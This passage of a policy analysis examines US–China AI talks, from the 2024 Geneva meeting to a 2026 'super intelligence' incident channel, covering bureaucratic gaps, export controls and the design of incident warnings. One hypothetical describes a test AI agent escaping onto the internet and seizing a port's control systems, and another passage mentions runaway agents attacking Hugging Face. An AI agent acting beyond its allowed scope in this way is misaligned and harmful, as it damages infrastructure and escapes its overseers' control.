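Both governments kept public expectations low. A US official told reporters beforehand that the talks would not focus on "any particular deliverables", according to NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Americans planned to discuss technical risks and how each country defines "risk" and "safety", and expected no joint statement, Han (2024) reported in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*. The Chinese foreign ministry listed the technological risks of AI, global governance and an open-ended item, "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

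### Seven hours in a Geneva hotel

Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. The Commerce Department also sent representatives. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours.

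Neither government listed its defense ministry among the participants, and without the Pentagon or the PLA, the delegations could hardly have worked out how an armed drone should behave near a foreign ship. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) nevertheless describes the meeting as focused on military applications. The official summaries don't mention any, but the subject did come up. The Japan Times reports that both sides stressed their wish to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer.

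Each government published its own summary. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". In its summary, translated by Geopolitechs, China called the discussion professional and constructive and argued that the United Nations should take the leading role in governing AI. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the version on the Chinese government's English site, reported that the Chinese side stated its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression". Neither summary announced an agreement or a date for another meeting.

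Four people who attended the Geneva talks said the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026)). Jake Sullivan, who oversaw the effort as national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He believed Xi and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, sincerely accepted the need to cooperate but felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

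Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it has claimed. If he is right, the Chinese delegation may have played down the danger as a bargaining tactic, whereas Sullivan's view implies that it mostly meant what it said.

The named witnesses are all American. A Chinese participant could fairly reply that export controls were an issue of "respective concern" and therefore on the agreed agenda. From Beijing's point of view, the Americans were asking for cooperation on AI safety while trying to stop China from buying the chips it needed to build AI.

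### Was the meeting unprepared?

Ryan Hass called the talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", which is harsher than anything the named participants have said in public. Hass had left government years earlier and did not say how he knew. The two governments had also had six months to prepare since the Woodside summit.

But a government can spend months on its own position without agreeing with the other side on the meeting's purpose. Hass complained specifically that the two sides arrived with different expectations, and the published summaries and the four attendees' accounts support that complaint. "Shambolic" may still be too strong for a first meeting that passed without an incident or a walkout and was followed three months later by an agreement to try again.

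Later analysts disagree about who attended. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The Asia Society's July 2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, says that generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council staffed the channel, and that it badly lacked technical expertise.

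The two descriptions may differ mainly in what "technical" means. Chhabra and Center specialized in technology policy, so they were technical compared with the head of a North America department, but their job was not to test AI models. Commerce was still setting up the US AI Safety Institute to do that, and it is unclear from the official summaries whether any of the institute's staff went to Geneva.

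More engineers on the American side would probably not have made the meeting succeed. Geopolitechs wrote at the time that the makeup of the Chinese delegation suggested Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as part of US–China relations, much like talks on climate change, with AI safety as a secondary concern. American engineers explaining how to test a model would have needed Chinese counterparts who also tested models. The unofficial group that met in Thailand the same week had an easier task, since many of its members had known one another for years and none of them could be asked to lift export controls.

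### Why no second round followed

In late August 2024 Sullivan met Wang in Beijing and told reporters afterward that they had discussed "work towards another round" of the dialogue, according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024). In the firmer Chinese account, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, the two sides agreed to arrange the second round at a suitable time, along with a video call between military commanders.

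The disagreement that had dominated Geneva was no closer to being resolved. Sullivan defended American technology restrictions as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, and Wang told him to stop suppressing China's economy and technology. The American election was ten weeks away, so Chinese officials had good reason to wait for the result, though none has said publicly that they did. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons followed in November, but it was a single sentence, which the two governments could prepare for their presidents without a second round of talks on AI.

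A week after Geneva, RSIS (2024), a Singapore research institute, warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. During the transition, Sullivan urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but thought they "didn't seem particularly interested". Gewirtz recalled that JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked the idea of AI safety, so the American side no longer wanted the talks. The special envoy's position at the State Department also disappeared.

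The Asia Society blames the end of the channel primarily on staffing, because no institution with both technical ability and authority over advanced models was responsible for it. Staffing seems unlikely to be the main cause, since an administration that considered AI safety nonsense would have dropped a well-staffed dialogue too. But it probably explains why the dialogue was so easy to drop. There was no permanent office in Washington to argue for keeping it, and after Chhabra, Center and Sullivan left, hardly anyone was responsible for setting a date for another meeting.

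The idea revived after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new AI model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software. Within weeks, officials in the administration that had dismissed AI safety were quietly exploring an emergency channel with Beijing, the Los Angeles Times reported. Mythos had given them concrete evidence of a danger that the Geneva delegations could discuss only as a possibility.

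### Who knows and who decides

The Asia Society argues that an "expertise-authority gap" will limit any new dialogue. In both countries, the people who know most about testing advanced AI models often lack the authority to regulate them or speak for the government, and those who have that authority often can't test the models. The analysis lists five things a government needs: technical evaluation, national security review, attention to industry, diplomatic coordination and political approval. All five exist in Washington, but no single agency has them all.

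The table gives the main bodies. The last column is partly inference from their duties.

| Body | What it knows | What it can decide | Its stake in talks with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House staff | Cyber and technology policy, and what the president wants | Which agency prevails in a dispute | A result for the next summit |
| State Department | Negotiation, arms control and escalation | The wording of a text, but nothing about AI models | A lasting channel, if it gets to run one |
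| Treasury | Finance and economic talks with Beijing | Part of the new framework for testing models | Protecting banks from AI-assisted hacking |
| Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | How to test the leading companies' models | Nothing binding | Comparing methods of testing |
| National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department | Cyber attack and defense | Which models count as powerful enough for special review | Learning about Chinese systems without exposing its own methods |
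| Energy Department | Whether models could help someone build a nuclear weapon | Little outside its own laboratories | Keeping that knowledge from other countries and terrorists |
| Rest of the Defense Department | Weapons, exercises and the PLA | Its own weapons policy, and contacts with the PLA within the law | Avoiding accidents without losing capability |

The gap between expertise and authority is clearest at CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. The Asia Society says CAISI has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their systems. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can't license a model or delay its release.

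Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' ability to hack. It gave the main decision, which models count as "covered frontier models", to the director of the NSA. Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order rules out any mandatory license.

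The order gives Commerce only a consulting role. The May draft had left the department out of the consultations entirely, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order also doesn't require the NSA director to consult Commerce before designating a model. The director could still ask CAISI for help, and would be wise to, but doesn't have to.

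By late August the NSA's deputy director was saying that the agency wanted access to "all" models, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The agency has the experts, computers and political influence to close much of the gap at home. But it is an odd choice for a meeting with Chinese officials because spying on China is part of its job, and the Asia Society considers it unlikely to take part in the early stages of a dialogue. An American delegation may therefore include CAISI staff who can explain a test but can't make decisions, without anyone from the NSA, which decides which models are dangerous.

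The classified tests create another difficulty. In a Carnegie Endowment (2026) article, analysts recommended that the two countries first discuss how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organize red teams. The United States now has a process for testing models for hacking risks, but its negotiators can't show it to China. The secrecy is useful because a published threshold would reveal something about what the NSA can do. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie said on ChinaTalk that learning to test for a dangerous capability may also indirectly help engineers build it. He still thought the two sides could share fairly general information about their methods, and that Americans would benefit if Chinese companies tested more carefully.

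The Energy Department may have the easiest subject to discuss with China. Since April 2024, its National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting for knowledge that could help spread nuclear and radiological weapons. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants a third party to acquire that knowledge, so the Asia Society suggests starting there. Hacking is more sensitive because each government suspects the other of it.

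### One proposal's route through the agencies

If China offered to compare how the two countries test language models that advise military commanders, the offer would be close to the exchange of testing principles on Kahl's list. That exchange looked easy because it would not take any capability away from either country.

CAISI's staff would know how to test the underlying model but not how an army corps uses it. The Defense Department knows that, and its lawyers would have to check the proposal against the limits on contacts with the PLA. The NSA would want to ensure that comparing methods did not reveal its classified ones. Export-control officials elsewhere in the Commerce Department would ask whether explaining a test to foreigners transferred controlled technology. The State Department would draft a reply, and White House staff would settle any disagreements.

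The idea can fail even if no agency opposes it. If each of the seven bodies in the table had a 90 percent chance of approving by the deadline, and each decided independently, the chance that all seven would approve is only 48 percent. In practice, they watch one another and the president, so a clear instruction from the White House would raise all seven chances, and a rumor that the president had lost interest would lower them.

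Rules for ships and drones would face much less of this problem. The officers in the maritime consultations know how ships behave near each other, and they work for the organizations that would have to follow the rules. The Asia Society's analysis concerns advanced commercial models, which matter to the armed forces mainly through intelligence analysis, decision support and cyber operations. The analysis therefore explains the slow progress on testing and on defining AI incidents better than it explains the lack of a minimum-distance rule for uncrewed boats.

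### Turnover, Congress and export controls

Political appointees usually leave when an administration ends, but some have recently left much sooner. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as head of CAISI four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office, replaced him. By November the center again had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

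The center, founded under Biden, also now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised reasonable concerns about the center's independence. The change could help talks with China, though, because testers who report to the White House may find it easier to get a decision. But Chinese officials, and everyone else, would have more reason to suspect that politics had influenced the test results.

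Members of Congress add pressure from outside the executive branch. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, said of an AI channel, "I'm not sure that China is a trustworthy partner", and predicted that it would involve the theft of intellectual property (Semafor). In the same period the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to further restrict China's access to the machines that make advanced chips, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai. Officials are still free to talk about AI safety, but one who appears to have made a concession can expect a congressional hearing about it.

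In Geneva, Beijing wanted relief from export controls above all, and American officials of both parties have refused to offer it in exchange for cooperation on safety. MacCarthy and Schonander, who favor the talks, want the controls kept out of them. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter controls and thinks they are compatible with cooperation on safety, agrees. They reason that both countries benefit if each makes its AI safer, so neither should need concessions from the other to do it.

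This is sensible, but it requires Beijing to accept that the controls are a separate matter. Trump has made that harder to argue. According to the Fudan account, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged after the May 2026 summit that the president had announced certain chips could be sold to China. If American officials say the controls are not negotiable and the president then relaxes some of them, Chinese negotiators may reasonably keep asking for concessions on them.

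The controls have also spread from chips to models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its newest models. It soon lifted the order for one, but a month later it still limited the more capable one to approved American users. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess the safety of a system they can't use, but to people in Washington that sounds like a request for the technology.

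### Who can speak for Beijing

China has much the same problem, though less of it is visible from outside. The foreign ministry represents the country in AI talks, but the Asia Society notes that it lacks the rank, budget and technical ability to direct the PLA, the police and security agencies, the internet regulator or the economic planners. The military follows commercial AI through its own science commission. China also has no close equivalent of CAISI. Americans sometimes mistake the China AI Safety and Development Association for one, but it is a network of institutes that does not test models itself, although several of its members do. The ministry relies heavily on outside experts, including a Tsinghua institute whose honorary dean, Fu Ying, helped launch the dialogue with Brookings, so some of the scholars in the unofficial talks also provide expertise for the official ones. Beijing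 could solve the authority problem by sending somebody more senior. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumor from mid-2026 that it might choose Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff and a member of the party's top leadership. Cai could speak for far more of the system than Yang Tao could, but he would need testers and military officers with him to understand what he was agreeing to.

### Bureaucracy and mistrust

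The Asia Society suggests that bureaucratic capacity "may be the more immediate constraint" on AI talks than mistrust, which it still considers fundamental. It argues that leaders who endorse a dialogue will get "a channel rather than a process" if no agency can test models, set thresholds and follow up.

Some events in 2026 support the opposing view, that agencies organize quickly when their leaders insist. In early May, Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. Within days, Trump and Xi agreed to hold such talks. Hass pointed out that the two presidents agreed knowing they would meet again in September, which put pressure on their staffs to show progress by then. Just before that meeting, American officials announced plans for an incident line (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before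 the first AI crisis*). The June executive order gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for testing models, and they finished it in August.

Such speed has limits. As of September, the White House had not released the testing framework (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). In mid-October, it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. An American negotiator would need to know whether the framework prevented such sharing before discussing joint work on testing. Leaders had also insisted on the Geneva meeting, which took place six months later as instructed.

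The Geneva talks are weak evidence that bureaucracy was the main obstacle. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI, the Chinese wanted relief from export controls, and neither would give the other what it wanted. Better staff work could usefully have exposed this disagreement before the delegations met, but would not have resolved it. After January 2025, the American government no longer wanted to talk.

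The Asia Society's argument fits the present situation better, because both presidents now say they want a dialogue. How much the argument matters depends on what the presidents ask for. A statement of principle, such as the one in Lima, needs only a few diplomats and a little of the leaders' time. Comparing test methods, or agreeing on which failures count as serious, takes people who can discuss the same subject every few months and remember what the other side said before. The members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have been able to do this since 2019, partly because they keep their seats after an election.

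Mistrust and bureaucracy are also hard to separate. The United States doesn't trust China, so it keeps its tests of models' hacking ability secret from Chinese officials, and that secrecy is one reason the agencies with the most authority are unlikely to attend talks. An official who mistrusts the talks can delay them by asking for another review, and to outsiders the delay looks like the result of an overloaded office.

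A discussion of how to organize a red team would be a fair test of the two explanations. It requires little trust, because it involves no classified thresholds and no access to anyone's models. But it does require a few experienced testers on each side who are allowed to travel and who stay in their jobs long enough to take part. If both presidents back such a discussion and it still doesn't happen, the bureaucratic explanation will look much stronger than it does for Geneva.

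## The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Official talks on AI had resumed that year after Trump and Xi agreed to them in Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who were already negotiating on trade, took on AI as well. The Treasury Department led the talks for the United States, although it neither tests AI models nor commands weapons. By early December, neither government had said publicly which incidents the channel was for or who would answer it.

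### From Beijing to New York

In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" to the United States on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). By mid-September he was open to discussing "shared risks" with the Chinese (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). These positions are compatible, since a government that wants to stay ahead can still want to hear about its rival's accidents. Together they suggest that the American side wanted warnings and had little interest in limits.

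Bessent and He Lifeng met on September 20 at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. Lonergan writes that US officials proposed a dialogue in which each government would notify the other of AI-related national security incidents. Bessent argued that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency". The two sides did not discuss chip export controls, which had dominated the Geneva talks in 2024. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

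Bessent sounded more certain. He told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to set up a formal dialogue with an emergency line, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞. He hoped they would work out protocols for the main risks, and named runaway AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) and non-state actors, including those active in cyberspace. He said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. The Chinese account described the AI talks as part of consultations on economic and trade issues (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*).

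The summit began in Washington that Thursday. On Friday Kelly and colleagues, of the Institute for Security and Technology, wrote that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing both the dialogue and the channel, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Both accounts can be right, because the fact sheet records a decision to set up the dialogue and the channel, and neither government has published a joint text explaining how they will work.

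### "Super intelligence" and AI

The American fact sheet says the two countries will establish a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", hold the next exchange by November 2026, and form "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese readout, as quoted by Lonergan, says the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its misuse and abuse. This wording treats the dialogue as already under way, and the quoted passage mentions no deadline or channel. Beijing later welcomed the dialogue, calling it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Still, the fact sheet is a more reliable guide to Washington's understanding of the agreement than to Beijing's.

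The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Chinese officials have shown little sign of using the term. In Xinhua's English account of the leaders' next meeting, Xi refers to "artificial intelligence", and "super intelligence" appears only in the report of what Trump said (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

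The name matters because the channel has no written definition of an incident. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than people, while Trump uses it for AI in general. The faulty software on Blue's patrol boat fits only Trump's meaning. An official deciding whether to report its mistake would have little besides the name to go on. The unofficial teams at Brookings and Tsinghua spent years comparing definitions to avoid this problem.

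### Did the November exchange take place?

On November 10 Bessent spoke at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs one of the older unofficial dialogues. The Treasury released his prepared remarks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also described a direct channel for prompt alerts about serious incidents involving either country's models. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) lists the channel among the things the two sides still expected to do, so it was probably not yet working seven weeks after the summit.

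Bessent said the United States would make super intelligence a focus of its consultations in Shenzhen, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The same day, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

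It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The leaders discussed AI with Bessent present, so American officials could count that conversation as the exchange. But neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, named anyone who attended one, or published a result. Officials may have met quietly during the trade talks, as they did in New York, or the session may have been delayed. A quiet meeting could still be useful, but the dialogue is supposed to make the two governments easier to understand, and outsiders can't tell whether it met its first deadline.

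The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. According to AsiaOne, Bessent described it as one of the trip's major achievements and said competition over AI would not affect it. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention the understanding.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. An announcement about the channel could come there, although tariffs will also take up their time.

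### Why the Treasury, and what it costs

The trade talks offered two senior officials who met often and had their leaders' attention, which AI diplomacy had lacked since Geneva. He Lifeng far outranks Yang Tao, who led the Chinese delegation in 2024. The presidents' timetable also helped. Bessent pointed out that American and Chinese leaders had never met so often in one year.

However, the arrangement exposes the AI channel to trade disputes, because the same officials handle both tariffs and AI incidents. The governments' tariff truce was due to expire on November 10, and its future was still undecided after Shenzhen. If it collapses, those officials would have to stop discussing tariffs, and China might not keep the AI channel open through a trade war. It has suspended military talks before, over Taiwan.

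Export controls have also become a point of dispute again. On November 12, China Daily accused Washington in an editorial of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. Four days later, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers rent. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes that the meeting left open, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the détente. Bessent and He Lifeng were able to leave chips off the agenda of their Sunday meeting in New York, but other parts of the American government can still reopen the issue.

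Bessent's authority at home is also limited. On the day of the fact sheet, Trump said that Bessent would not become his AI czar, and that he would appoint a separate AI adviser and create an "AI force" (The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026)). Bessent has also voiced differences with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, over chip restrictions, though he played down the disagreement after Shenzhen. Their relationship matters for the dialogue because Bessent wants, among other things, to compare test methods with the Chinese, and the government's best model testers work in Lutnick's department.

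Neither lead, Bessent or He Lifeng, can give orders to his country's military.

### Following one warning down the line

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can hack and has mistakenly connected the test to the internet. By 2 a.m. in Shanghai, the agent has entered the control system of a container port, and the cranes have stopped. The port's engineers see commands arriving from American servers, and because the navy also ships supplies through the port, the PLA hears about the incident within the hour.

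This is plausible. In the CNBC interview, Bessent discussed an attack by runaway AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools. He blamed OpenAI's management for it, "not a group of agents", and said AI companies could slow down whenever they liked.

For a warning to help the port, the company has to notice what its agent is doing and tell the US government. The company might first want its lawyers to decide how much to admit. Then someone in Washington has to judge the incident serious. The people best able to do so may be at the National Security Agency, which would want to consider what a warning reveals. Suppose the agent got in through a flaw in software that thousands of companies use. The warning would have to name the flaw to tell the port how to fix it, but naming it would also give Chinese hackers a way into every system that hadn't yet been repaired.

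After that, somebody has to send the message, and a person in Beijing has to read it and reach both the port and the PLA before either reacts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the governments' public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Berkowitz had already noted in September that it was unclear what kinds of incident the channel covered and what a notification would contain. The governments also haven't said whether a warning is compulsory. Bessent says a country "can" alert the other, which sounds voluntary.

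The words "its models" leave another gap, because Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download. If a criminal in a third country uses one to attack an American hospital, the model is Chinese in one sense, but Beijing may not know about the attack. After Shenzhen, Bessent complained of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. If he expects Beijing to report such cases, he is asking for something it often can't do, but without those reports the channel misses a kind of incident that worries him.

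The victim also often learns of an incident first. In the example, the port's engineers discover the intrusion before anyone in Washington does, and they need a way to ask whether the Americans did it on purpose. It isn't clear that a channel for reporting one's own accidents could be used to ask that.

It is also unclear whether the channel covers weapons. In Lonergan's account of New York, the Americans proposed notification of "AI-related national security incidents", which would surely include a stray armed drone. In November Bessent spoke of incidents involving models, which suggests the large commercial systems that companies test before release. If both descriptions are accurate, the plan became narrower or at least vaguer in seven weeks. The public accounts don't name any defense official from either country as a participant in the AI dialogue. The two militaries are separately negotiating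 a memorandum on crisis communication.

If Blue and Green had had both arrangements on the night of the shooting at the reef, Blue would have had to choose between them. The defense line would be the natural choice for an incident involving a patrol boat, and the AI channel for a software fault. Using both would be sensible if the two offices gave the same account. If the engineers reported a known problem with rain while the admirals said only that they were investigating, Green would have good reason not to believe either.

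### What the outside experts had asked for

Godek and Elmgren, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed the fullest design for such a channel. Their "AI Risk and Incident Dialogue" would have four functions: agreeing on definitions, sharing information routinely, setting notification procedures, and consulting after an incident to review what happened. Representatives appointed by each government would lead a coordinating group. Its subgroups on military and non-military matters would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. For military AI in the physical world, Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing channels, including the maritime safety talks and the telephone link between the defense ministries.

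The table sets their design beside what the governments have made public.

| Proposed element | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shared definitions of AI risks and incidents | Bessent wants common protocols on the main risks, but no definition has appeared |
| Routine exchange of information | Agreed in general terms, with testing before release as one expected topic |
| Procedures for notification | A channel agreed, without thresholds, deadlines or a form of message |
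| Consultation and review after an incident | Nothing announced |
| Regular meetings | One exchange due by November, and no published schedule after it |
| Technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry | No list of participants |
| A military subgroup | Nothing announced |
| Existing defense channels adapted to AI | The channels still operate, with no public mention of AI |

The governments adopted little beyond the parts that need a decision by leaders. The missing parts require offices, named people and a shared understanding of what went wrong last time. Some of this may exist in private. It would be normal for officials to agree on a channel first and fill in the procedures later, although the 1963 hotline memorandum included an annex on spare parts from the start.

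The agreement includes almost none of the specifically military ideas. Neither government has announced that it will give notice of drone exercises, require human authorization for weapons in peacetime encounters or adopt a standard for investigating accidents. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods resembles the exchange of testing principles on Kahl's list, but it covers models that companies are about to release, not weapons that armed forces are about to use. Another of Kahl's suggestions, a way to authenticate official messages, would suit this channel because a third party could cause panic by forging a warning that the other country's AI had escaped.

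Lonergan notes that the agreement would leave the balance of AI power between the two countries unchanged, which largely explains why it was possible. But Lonergan's account of the shared danger starts with military uses, above all the part AI might play in decisions about nuclear weapons, whereas Bessent's list of risks includes no weapon belonging to either state. Kelly and colleagues, whose title says that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking", emphasize repeated meetings, but so far the public can't confirm even the one due in November.

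### Starting with the easier dangers

There is a reasonable case for leaving weapons until later. Neither government wants a terrorist to design a virus with AI or an unsupervised AI agent to get into its power grid, so each benefits when the other prevents these things. Discussing these risks doesn't require either side to disclose how its missiles find their targets. The American law that restricts contact with the PLA does not apply when a Treasury official talks to a vice premier. The PLA also twice refused Pentagon requests to discuss military AI, so a plan that started with weapons might never have got under way.

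Covering civilian incidents should also give the channel more practice, because software faults that cross borders are likely to be much more common than armed drones that fire on the wrong boat. If the two sides exchange, say, ten warnings a year, their duty officers will learn how long a reply takes and which phrases cause trouble. A purely military line might go unused for a decade and then have to work perfectly. Civilian accidents can also turn into military ones, as at the port in Shanghai, where a quick explanation would spare the PLA from having to guess.

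Bessent's report from Shenzhen gives this argument some support. He said the presidents had agreed on a principle for military decisions within two months of a deal about incidents and non-state actors. If he is right, the civilian talks did not keep leaders away from the harder subject of military decisions, and may even have made it easier to raise.

The practice would go to civilian officials rather than to the military officers who need it. A Treasury official who has learned to trust a counterpart in He Lifeng's office cannot pass that trust on to a captain in the South China Sea. PLA officers who would rather not discuss AI could also point to the new dialogue and say that somebody else is handling it. The Cold War precedent is not encouraging. After setting up a hotline, Washington and Moscow took nine years to agree on rules for their ships, and the navies negotiated those rules themselves.

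Cooperating on cyber risks may also be harder than it looks. Each government hacks the other, so if one warned of a runaway AI agent, the other would suspect it of covering for a hacking operation that had been detected. Biological risks are probably the better place to start, since neither country has much to gain from a successful bioterrorist attack. Bessent's phrase "non-state actors" is broad enough to include these risks, though he did not mention them.

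The US military already relies on AI for targeting, and its new autonomous warfare command is less than a year away. If talks turned to drones only after five successful years on cyber and biology, both militaries would by then have built their tactics around drones, and any restriction would require them to give up more.

On balance, the case for starting with shared threats convincingly explains what Bessent and He Lifeng could agree on in September. It gives much less reason to expect further progress, because that depends on one set of officials building on another's work, and nobody has been assigned to coordinate the handover. The two militaries could write an annex on uncrewed craft without waiting for that, while the Treasury works on runaway agents.

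### If nobody picks up

China has left American calls unanswered in past crises, which is the obvious reason to doubt any new line. That problem is partly reduced for AI incidents. In 2023 Washington wanted a conversation, which required a Chinese minister with permission to hold one, but a warning about a runaway agent can do some good as a written message. If it lists the servers the agent is running on, an engineer on duty in Shanghai can block them without waiting for the party leadership to settle its position. The message has to reach that engineer, so who receives it matters more than the equipment.

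Questions are different because they need an answer. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 10 percent chance that the attack on the port is deliberate, and they ask Washington about it. Suppose also that an American government that had ordered the attack would ignore the question 90 percent of the time. If an innocent but disorganized American government would miss half of such messages, silence should raise the Chinese estimate only to about 17 percent. If an innocent government would answer 95 percent of them, silence should raise the estimate to about 67 percent.

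A reliable line therefore makes an unanswered message far more alarming, much as a notification agreement makes an unannounced exercise more alarming. An unreliable line causes less alarm when it fails, but the caller then learns almost nothing. A reliable line is still worth having, since an innocent government will nearly always reply. But if a duty officer falls asleep, or a ministry refuses to answer to show displeasure over tariffs, the silence could do real harm.

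Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour, so that each side knew the other's operators were at their machines. American and Chinese officials could similarly exchange a weekly message that contains no secrets and requires a reply from a named office within, say, 30 minutes. They could begin before they agree on what counts as a serious incident. Either government could then publish how often the other had replied on time, which would be the first public evidence that the channel, so far only mentioned in a fact sheet, is operating.
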